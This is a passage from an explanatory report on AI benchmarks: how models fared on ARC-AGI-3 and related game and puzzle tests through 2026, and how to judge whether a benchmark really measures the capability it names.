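| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Leading competition entry | 53.5% |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3% |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 24% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
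| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 91.25% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Competition winner | 72.56% |

The first puzzles held out for about five years and the games for about five months.

Some of the progress on the puzzles probably came from practice on similar ones. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta. The ARC puzzles use this colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. *ARC-AGI-3* cites this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a lot of ARC data.

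### How models failed in early 2026

*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize wrote out a winning strategy for each public game and had AI coding tools compare it, step by step, with the model's reasoning. People then checked the findings. Three types of failure came up repeatedly.

The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out how to use it. In the game cd82, the player recreates a target shown in the corner by turning a bucket the right way and then dipping it. By its sixth step, Opus 4.7 had noted that one key turned the bucket and another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two into a plan and scored 0%.

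Models also mistook the games for ones they had seen in training. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, the symbol-matching game, as Breakout, an arcade game about bouncing a ball off a paddle to break bricks. It scored 0% too. In other games, models mentioned Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong in their reasoning, and wasted moves on actions that would have worked in those games.

The third failure was finishing a level without learning the game. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions even though it wrongly assumed that a click teleported the active character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

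The two models went wrong in different ways. Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it, even if it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect correctly but then kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi.

These replays show what went wrong more clearly than why. GPT-5.5's normal runs did not include its reasoning, so the foundation used a separate run that prompted the model to explain itself more, and this prompting may have changed how it played. There is also no equivalent study of human players, who failed more than half of their attempts at the public games. Some of them may also have mistaken a game for Tetris.

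Forgetting could explain some of the failures. At step 227 of ar25, Opus discovered that it could move the mirror's axis, but it then started inventing rules about punching holes. The official harness had room for only about 42 screens, so by that point Opus could probably no longer see most of the game. Forgetting is less likely to explain the failure in cd82, where Opus made its two discoveries within six steps.

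Like GPT-5.6 Sol with the Schema harness, GPT-5.5 did far better when someone else organised the work. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) let GPT-5.5 simulate each game in code and store notes, and required it to make a prediction with every batch of moves, so that each batch tested an idea. GPT-5.5 then completed 118 of the 183 levels in the public games and scored 50.2%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester, who had no such help, scored a similar 48%.

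*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent from May that could build useful working models of the games in code. The agent's main weakness was that it did not reliably explore, compare rival theories or use the models it had built.

### How GPT-6 Astra played

ARC Prize found that Astra's notes were unusually precise. Astra described each game in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order. In the game s5i5, which has coloured mechanisms that extend and retract, Astra wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. In another game, Astra used one short line to record the turn, its position, that it was carrying nothing and that it was facing west.

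With notes like these, a player can turn an observation into a rule to plan with, which Opus failed to do in cd82. The notes also save space: the plan for s5i5 takes 40 characters, while a single screen takes at least 4,096. But ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, and it chose these examples without testing how much the shorthand raised Astra's score. Under the standard harness, where a model relies on the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored only 62.7%.

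With the provider adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. If that reduction were typical, Astra would need about 19 actions on a level that takes a person 40.

People may have had less reason than Astra to save moves. Their instructions mentioned only winning, they earned a bonus for each game they solved, and trying a key was often quicker than working out what it would do. Astra did not know how ARC Prize would score it either, but a model that reasons before every move does that thinking anyway. The result shows that Astra needed less experience of a game than people used, but people might need less than they used if they were trying to save moves.

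The leading models tended either to fail or, once they had worked out the rules, to play about as efficiently as people. Before the launch, the foundation had predicted that people would remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games, because it expected the systems to need far more exploration.

A better model and a better harness both contributed to the rise over the summer. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July with the official harness, and Astra scored 62.7% in September with a similar one. The newer model therefore accounts for roughly 55 points. The provider adapter added another 36 points. With the adapter, Astra used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) on the games it solved under both harnesses.

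### What open models achieved in the 2026 competition

In its annual competition, ARC Prize doesn't allow internet access during the evaluation, which excludes models like GPT and Claude, and entrants have to publish their code to win a prize. The scores therefore show what people can build from openly available models on limited hardware.

The foundation announced the results on December 4. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, up from the previous year's 24%, and that four teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score. The winning program is well ahead of the average person, who gets 53% to 66% on these puzzles, depending on the source. One entrant's model scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard with only 76 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the NVIDIA team's 2025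 model.

The company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with a score of 72.56%, but nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. According to ARC Prize, the company had won an interim prize in June with an entry in which a small open model played the games by writing and running Python programs.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. For the puzzles, several agents separately wrote and tested programs, and another step inspected and revised their answers. For the games, each agent tested its ideas in short batches of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code. The agents could consult these files when earlier parts of the game were no longer in the model's working memory.

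The team shrank the model to run on a single graphics card, with nine hours for the games. Its best entries scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. These figures come from the public leaderboards, so they are not directly comparable with the winners' final scores. Frieder attributes the results to many design and training choices, so the files alone do not explain them. Still, the team did not train on the test games or use a separately learned exploration strategy. In March 2026, no commercial model had reached 1% on this kind of game, but by the end of the year a compressed open model with organised notes could solve most games of this kind.

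### Exploring a world before the test

In ARC-AGI-3, a player can win by finding one route that works, without understanding much of the rest of the game. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced WorldTest, a method that checks for broader understanding. The player first explores a small world with no goal or score, resetting it at will and deciding when to stop. The player then gets a task that depends on how the world works.

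Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 grid worlds, including a plant-growth simulation, a sandcastle world and the strategy game Nim. Each comes with three tasks:

- **Prediction:** the player watches a recording with parts hidden and picks the missing piece of the last picture from six options.
- **Change detection:** one of the rules changes partway through, and the player has to report when.
- **Planning:** the player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resetting.

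The researchers tested 517 people and five models: o3, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. People did better than every model in every world and on every type of task.

However, the human baseline is the 80th percentile of the scores of the 20 people who attempted each problem, so it is close to the level of the better participants. The researchers chose it to represent someone who was making an effort. On a task that is marked right or wrong, about five successes out of 20 are enough for full marks. If all 20 people guessed on a prediction task, the baseline would get full marks about 23% of the time, while a single guesser would be right 17% of the time. The models got one attempt per problem. The gap between a typical participant and a model is therefore smaller than the published one. Other conditions favored the models, because the worlds ran in real time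 for people, while the models had no clock and could see their full history.

Warrier and colleagues think people did better because they experimented better. They report that resets made up 12.5% of people's actions and waiting another 12.5%, while no model reached 7% for the two combined. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because the researchers counted each distinct action once, so a model that clicked on many different cells would have a low share of resets however often it reset. People also waited automatically whenever they paused to think.

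Other measures support the explanation better. People reset more often than the average model in 33 of the 43 worlds, and Claude never reset in 31 of them. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overlap between their actions before and after a reset was 0.64, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. Someone who repeats five moves and changes the sixth can see what the sixth one does. The models also often stuck to a rule from the exploration phase after evidence against it had appeared in their own reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that none of this proves that resetting caused the higher scores.

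They also suggest that more computing power won't close the whole gap, because in 18 of the worlds, more expensive models did not do steadily better. But a world counted among the 18 if even one model scored lower than a cheaper one. Each model also had only one try at each of three problems per world, so some of the 18 could easily be there by chance.

No AutumnBench scores for late-2026 models seem to be public. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make it likely that the gap has shrunk, but they don't show that a model would explore as well without a goal.

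### Popular games and repeated play

*AI GameStore* uses simplified versions of popular, highly rated games from Apple's App Store and Steam, a shop for computer games. Ying and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write these versions, then played them and told the model what to fix. Each game took about half an hour to make. The games are more familiar than those in ARC-AGI-3, because many resemble well-known games and the models being tested received a description of each.

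People played for two minutes in real time. For the models, the game paused after every second of play while they looked at recent screenshots, updated their notes and chose their next actions. Models took 12 to 18 times as long as people to play the same two minutes.

The best model's overall score was 8.5% of the median person's, but that isn't typical of its scores on individual games. The models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games and mostly reached 10% to 30% of the human score on the others. Ying and colleagues set the median person's score at 100, counted anything below 1 as 1, and took the geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. A model that scored 25 on two thirds of the games and 1 on the rest would have a geometric mean of about 8.5 and an ordinary average of 17, both far below the median person's 100.

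The models did about as badly on games that need little timing, so slow reactions explain little of the gap. They were weakest on games that require memory, planning or learning how an unfamiliar world works, and they did worse when a game combined several of these demands. The harness may be partly responsible, because a model's memory consisted only of its notes and a few recent screens and actions. A similar restriction hurt GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on ARC-AGI-3. As with AutumnBench, there seem to be no published results for newer models.

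Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor *AI GameStore* tests whether a player gets better by playing the same game again, as people usually do. Epoch AI had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play the card game Earthborne Rangers 10 or 30 times. The models had the rulebook, and Epoch AI encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes, but their scores barely improved. This suggests that learning across many sessions is a separate difficulty from working out the rules within one, though all three models are older than Astra.

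### Which explanations of the early gap survived

The best-supported explanation is that models lost track of what they had learned, partly because the harness discarded it. Restoring their memory raised scores by tens of points for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The competition result also supports this explanation. According to Faisal, the winning paper came from Alexis Fox and colleagues, who gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search the record with code.

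Poor experimenting is also still a plausible explanation for the weak results of models up to the middle of 2026. It fits the replays, how rarely models used resets on AutumnBench, and the success of harnesses that make a model test its predictions. Those harnesses usually improve memory as well, so their results can't separate the effects of poor experimenting from those of poor memory. Astra had no such harness in ARC Prize's main test, so if it once experimented poorly, training had largely fixed that for games of this kind.

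The prediction that people would keep their lead in efficiency has failed. *ARC-AGI-3* claims that AI reasoning works only where a model already knows the subject and gets exact feedback on its answers. The strict version of that claim has failed too, because Astra solved nearly all of the games, which draw on very little knowledge and give almost no feedback until a level ends. A weaker version could still be true if OpenAI trained Astra on large numbers of similar invented games, because Astra would then have gained the knowledge through practice. Outsiders can't check this without the training data.

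## Judging whether a benchmark specifies the capability it names

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 shows that the model can win a particular kind of game. Whether the score also shows that Astra learns new things as efficiently as people do depends on how well the benchmark specifies that capability. A benchmark specifies a capability if it fixes which inputs must lead to which outputs and only a system with the capability can meet those requirements. It doesn't have to fix how the system produces the outputs.

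### What a system must do and how it does it

Ying and colleagues explain what AI benchmarks measure using three levels that the vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 for describing anything that processes information. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the steps and representations it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical machinery.

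At the computational level, sorting a list of names means producing the same names in alphabetical order. A person might repeatedly pick out the earliest remaining name, while a computer might sort several short lists and merge them, and both would meet the specification. Ying and colleagues place most AI benchmarks closest to the computational level, because only the answers affect the score.

A benchmark defines a task much less completely than a full specification does. The rule "alphabetical order" determines the right output for any list, but a benchmark of 500 lists determines it only for those 500. A program that had stored the 500 answers would pass, and so would one that looked only at first letters, if no list contained two names starting with the same letter. The builder therefore has to include items on which such programs fail, and say what wider range of inputs the 500 lists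 represent.

François Chollet's definition of intelligence shows how much a test can differ from the definition behind it. In 2019 he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, rather than skill at any one task. By this definition, a program that plays chess brilliantly after millions of practice games may be less intelligent than a person who plays fairly well after a hundred.

*ARC-AGI-3* turns the definition into a test by counting the actions players need in new games, where they have to acquire the skill during the test. The paper lists other resources an efficient learner might save, including data, time, computing power and risk, and calls the choice to combine them all into one count of actions "opinionated".

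The count starts with the player's first move, so it leaves out all earlier experience. Suppose two players each win a game in 100 moves, but the first has never played a video game and the second has practised on a million similar games. They get the same score, although the first would be far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. The test matches the definition only to the extent that the games are new to the player.

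*ARC-AGI-3* also divides the capability into exploring, modelling how the game works, setting goals, and planning. A single score covers all four, so it can't show which one a weak player lacks. The games test goal-setting only in a limited sense. Each model has to find out what counts as winning, but the prompt states that its goal is to win, so it doesn't have to decide what is worth doing.

### Writing down the demands

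At a minimum, a benchmark's builder should say what the capability is. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024.

| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of its kind | 35% |
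| Compared models with a human baseline | 32% |
| Reported uncertainty or statistical tests | 16% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the papers gave a widely accepted definition of what they were measuring. These percentages are rough, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out benchmarks that require video or sound, so its figures may not hold for tests like IntPhys 2.

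Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, as a worked example. Its creators said the problems need only basic arithmetic and that the difficulty comes from reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they would like to know how much each skill contributes. Without that information, a low score could come from poor reading, and a high score only weakly supports a claim about logical reasoning in general.

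A benchmark also needs to specify the range of its items. Students take the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how the model handles larger numbers.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed ADeLe, a method for describing the demands of existing items. It rates each item on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Ratings run from 0, meaning the item doesn't require the ability at all, to 5 or more. A false-belief story like the one about Anna's keys might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers.

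GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks in this way. On a sample of items, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with those that five people had agreed on. GPT-4o's ratings showed that some benchmarks require much more than their names suggest. For example, a set of civil service exam questions is supposed to measure logical reasoning but also requires considerable ability on most of the other scales. Other benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty. Three tests of reasoning about time had few items that were very easy or very hard in that respect, so they couldn't distinguish well between models.

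Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about a later version of the study that appeared in Nature, adds that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another. The model's ability hasn't changed, but the second benchmark is more demanding.

ADeLe is least informative about the abilities in which people have most often led AI systems. All of its items are text, few of them require much spatial reasoning, and only about 300 were useful for measuring how well models understand other minds. The scales also describe demands in human terms, so a high rating for spatial reasoning doesn't describe what a spatial puzzle demands of a model that can solve it with algebra.

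### Ruling out other causes of failure

Like weak harnesses and disputed labels, plain mistakes in the answer key can make a model look as if it lacks a capability.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked the items and grading of several sets of physics problems. GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly scored 32.29% on one benchmark, but it averaged over 87% on the items that the experts kept. The two figures come from different sets of items, so faulty items and grading may not explain the whole 55-point difference. But across the benchmarks, the experts found many problems where the model's solution was correct and the official one was wrong, so they weren't simply discarding the problems that the model got wrong.

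None of this involved people taking the test. If a builder had assumed that experts would score 100%, the faulty items would have looked like a human lead. Giving the items to physicists would have exposed the problem, because they would have disagreed with the answer key too.

### Agreement with other measures

Two tests of the same capability should rank test takers in a similar order, and tests of different capabilities should agree less. Psychologists call these requirements convergent and discriminant validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied them to 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They dropped eight benchmarks because the scores were too close together or depended too much on the format of the answers.

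Different reasoning tests ranked the models similarly, but knowledge tests produced nearly the same ranking. A statistical model that gave each AI system a single ability predicted its answers to both kinds of question about as well as one that gave it two. Benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to give more similar results than benchmarks on the same subject, especially when a language model graded free-form answers.

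These results show that a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is little evidence of reasoning in particular, because models that score high on knowledge tests usually score high on it too. They don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing. Larger and newer models tend to be better at almost everything, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general effect. The scores could rise together for that reason, just as height and vocabulary rise together among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age. Comparing models of similar overall strength would be a better test.

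The method can also identify a benchmark with the wrong name. BBQ is a test of social bias, with items such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model may choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

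Few benchmarks of physical or social reasoning have been checked this way, but a rough check is possible for IntPhys and IntPhys 2, which both test intuitive physics. Across the six models whose scores on both were given earlier, the two rankings have a correlation of only about 0.2. It would probably be much higher if the tests measured the same capability equally well. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, and most scored so close to chance on IntPhys 2 that their order may be largely luck. Still, V-JEPA's near-perfect score on IntPhys didn't establish a general grasp of physics, since the model was close to chance on IntPhys 2.

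### Predicting results on new tasks

A score is most useful when it helps predict performance on untested tasks. A plain average is a poor predictor because it depends on the mix of items. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, got 62% of the items right in ADeLe's analysis of natural science knowledge. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items would lower its average to below 40%, even though the model had not changed.

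Zhou and colleagues instead define a model's ability as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama's ability on this scale was 4.3, and extra copies of the hard items wouldn't change that.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple program for each of 15 models to predict which items the model would get right, based on the items' ratings and how easy the answers were to guess. Given one item that the model solved and one that it failed, random guessing would give the solved item the higher chance of success 50% of the time. The programs did so 84% of the time for new items from familiar tasks, falling to 81% for unfamiliar tasks and 75% for unfamiliar benchmarks.

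Microsoft says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. Microsoft may have misread the measure just described, on which GPT-4o scored 88% for familiar tasks and 85% for unfamiliar ones in the preprint. The preprint came out in March 2025, so it covers no recent models.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that the earlier ARC puzzles had predictive power too. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low while developers mainly made models larger, then jumped when the first reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Reasoning models later proved valuable for programming. This is suggestive, but the foundation interpreted this single episode afterwards, and a prediction made in advance would be more convincing.

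ARC-AGI-3 would be easy to test this way. If it measures how well a model learns unfamiliar environments, models that do well on it should also have improved greatly on AutumnBench and AI GameStore. Testing Astra on those two benchmarks would help check this.

### Training for the test

Training for a test does no harm if the test covers the whole capability. Someone who practises everything a thorough driving test requires will learn to drive. Training is a problem when it raises the score more than it improves the capability. For instance, when researchers wrote new questions similar to those in GSM8K, models did significantly worse on them. Bean and colleagues think this is probably because the original questions, or close copies, were in the models' training data.

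Even when a benchmark's test items are secret, a model can practise on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could do this for the ARC puzzles. A model invents new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the practice puzzles could cover most of the rules that a secret puzzle might use.

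Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the digits 3 and 6 with the right colours in ARC's colour code, although its prompt never gave the code. This is the best-known sign that models have at least been exposed to a lot of ARC material. Assigning ARC's ten colours to digits at random would get both right about one time in 90, so the model had almost certainly learned the code in training.

It is much less clear how the model learned it. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, along with code and discussion, so a model could pick up the colours from ordinary web pages. The episode doesn't show that Google generated practice puzzles or that the model had seen any secret ones. It also doesn't show how much the model's score benefited, since knowing that 3 means green doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule. ARC Prize (2025) says it believes this kind of overfitting is helping models, but it can't tell whether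 the overfitting is intentional or exactly how much it helps.

A further test would be to swap the digits consistently, so that every 3 becomes an 8 and every 8 a 3. Most puzzles would be just as hard for a person, so a drop in a model's score would show that it had been relying on the usual format. If the score held up, the model might still have practised the kinds of rules that ARC uses, and only a new kind of task could rule that out. The foundation introduced a new kind of task with ARC-AGI-3, and scores fell below 1%. But its games were also harder in other ways, and scores depended more on the harness, so the fall doesn't measure how much practice had helped on the puzzles.

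How a model learned to solve ARC-like puzzles matters more for some claims than for others. A customer who only needs the puzzles solved has no reason to care, but someone who uses the score to measure intelligence in Chollet's sense does, because that definition gives less credit for skill that took more practice to acquire.

### Keeping the items that models fail

When researchers look for tasks that people do well and models do badly, the search itself can create part of the gap. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each item on any attempt. A researcher gives it 1,000 items and makes a benchmark from the 300 or so it gets wrong. The model's initial score on this benchmark is 0%, but it would score about 70% on a second attempt.

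Real items differ in difficulty, so a rerun usually recovers only part of the loss. In each row of the table, the model gets 70% of the original items right, and the researcher keeps only the items it gets wrong.

| Original items | Score at selection | Expected score on a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| All solved with probability 0.7 | 0% | 70% |
| Half solved with probability 0.9, half with 0.5 | 0% | 57% |
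| 70% always solved, 30% never solved | 0% | 0% |

Selecting for human success as well makes the problem worse. Suppose a person also solves every item with probability 0.7, and the researcher keeps the 21% of items that the person got right and the model got wrong. The benchmark then shows a gap of 100 points between two equally good test takers. Retesting both on the selected items would show no gap.

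*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) notes that few benchmarks for leading models measure whether a model gives consistent results over several runs.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical research questions selected for difficulty, reran the models used for selection five days later. In the rerun, 46.5% of the items near the cut-off crossed it, and 77 of the benchmark's 423 items no longer qualified. Those 77 had been easier from the start, with GPT-5.5 solving 78% of them and 56% of the others. Removing them lowered GPT-5.5's overall score by only 4 points and left the order of the three leading agents unchanged, so chance in the selection had a limited effect on these results.

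Even after retesting, the remaining items may not cover the whole capability. Bowman and Dahl point out in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that dropping whatever a model can already do may remove whole skills that the task requires. If a model handles falling and collisions but makes mistakes on scenes with glass, a physics test made of its failures would consist mostly of those scenes, and calling it a test of "physical reasoning" would be misleading.

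Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered test items with 18 models and found that the ranking of the models they tested could change depending on which model did the filtering. In smaller experiments with questions people wrote to fool a particular model, that model's score fell disproportionately.

ARC-AGI-3 largely avoids the problem of lucky failures. The foundation selected games by how well people and random play did on them, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes no step that removed a game because a leading model had solved it. The selection came earlier, during design, when the foundation chose a format it expected to be hard for AI and refined it using early tests with AI systems. Rerunning the March 2026 models wouldn't have closed the gap with humans, because they failed at nearly everything.

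The foundation replies to the selection objection that people have to be able to solve every game, so the designers can't create a gap just by making the games obscure. It also says the selection is deliberate, because the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, which the paper calls a moving target. Chollet suggested in December 2024 that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

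These replies support the claim that a gap exists, but not claims about its size. If people can learn a game and the best models repeatedly can't, the models lack something, however the designers found the game. But requiring that humans succeed and searching for games where AI fails both widen the gap, so one doesn't offset the other. "Humans 100%, AI below 1%" was a fair description of those games by the foundation's scoring, but it didn't estimate how far AI was behind people in general.

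To estimate that, researchers would have to define a range of tasks, then sample from it without looking at any model's results. Only 17% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used random sampling for even some of their items.

### Starting from a list of human abilities

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this. It uses research on human cognition to list ten faculties that a generally intelligent system should have. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Like Marr's computational level, the list describes what a system can do without specifying how.

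Each faculty would have several tests in different formats, with private items and an outside audit. Varying the formats should reduce the problem Desai and colleagues found, where tests agree because of how they are scored. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people a system outperforms on each faculty.

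Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one faculty "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". By that standard nearly everyone has them, since half of all people are below the median on any given faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People's abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten. The standard therefore requires a more even profile than most people have, and a system that is more capable overall than a typical person might still fail it.

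The framework has no results yet, and the published profiles are of imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are particularly scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In March, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework for Google DeepMind in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and launched a competition to build tests for it. Entrants may find it hard to test the faculties separately, because existing tests of reasoning and knowledge rank models in nearly the same order.

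Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because customers use the parts together and developers often don't disclose how they work. They accept the drawback that a model would seem more intelligent with a better harness, much as a person might with a calculator. Under this approach, Astra's score with the provider adapter would be the relevant one.

### What a closed gap proves

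A model that matches people on a benchmark disproves any claim that such models can't do the task, but it may still lack the capability the benchmark names. A system that could learn any skill as efficiently as people do should do well on ARC-AGI-3, so under fair conditions a low score is strong evidence against that ability. A high score is weaker evidence for it, because a narrower talent for small puzzle games would be enough to achieve one.

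ARC Prize calls Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 meaningful progress towards generalisation, but points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The foundation says it made clear when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI", so this caveat came before a model had passed the test.

The foundation is considering how its next benchmarks could test open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself. Most people can't improve an AI system, so a test of that ability would have to give up the principle that tasks are easy for ordinary people. The human baseline would probably have to come from experts.

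Forecasting is a useful comparison because some of the doubts about ARC-AGI-3 don't apply to it. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, from December 2026, compares professional forecasters with bots on Metaculus, a forecasting site. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

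Nobody can train a model on the answers to these forecasting questions, because the events haven't happened when the forecasts are due. For the same reason, nobody can pick questions that models will get wrong. The human baseline is also demanding, because it is a team of professionals. The tie between AI and this team is therefore better evidence that AI has caught up at the named task than a similar result on a fixed set of puzzles would be.

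A bot could still do well on this benchmark partly by finding and copying forecasts that people have already published, and it would then do worse on questions that nobody else had considered. Comparing the two teams on questions with no published forecasts would show how much of the bots' accuracy depends on copying.
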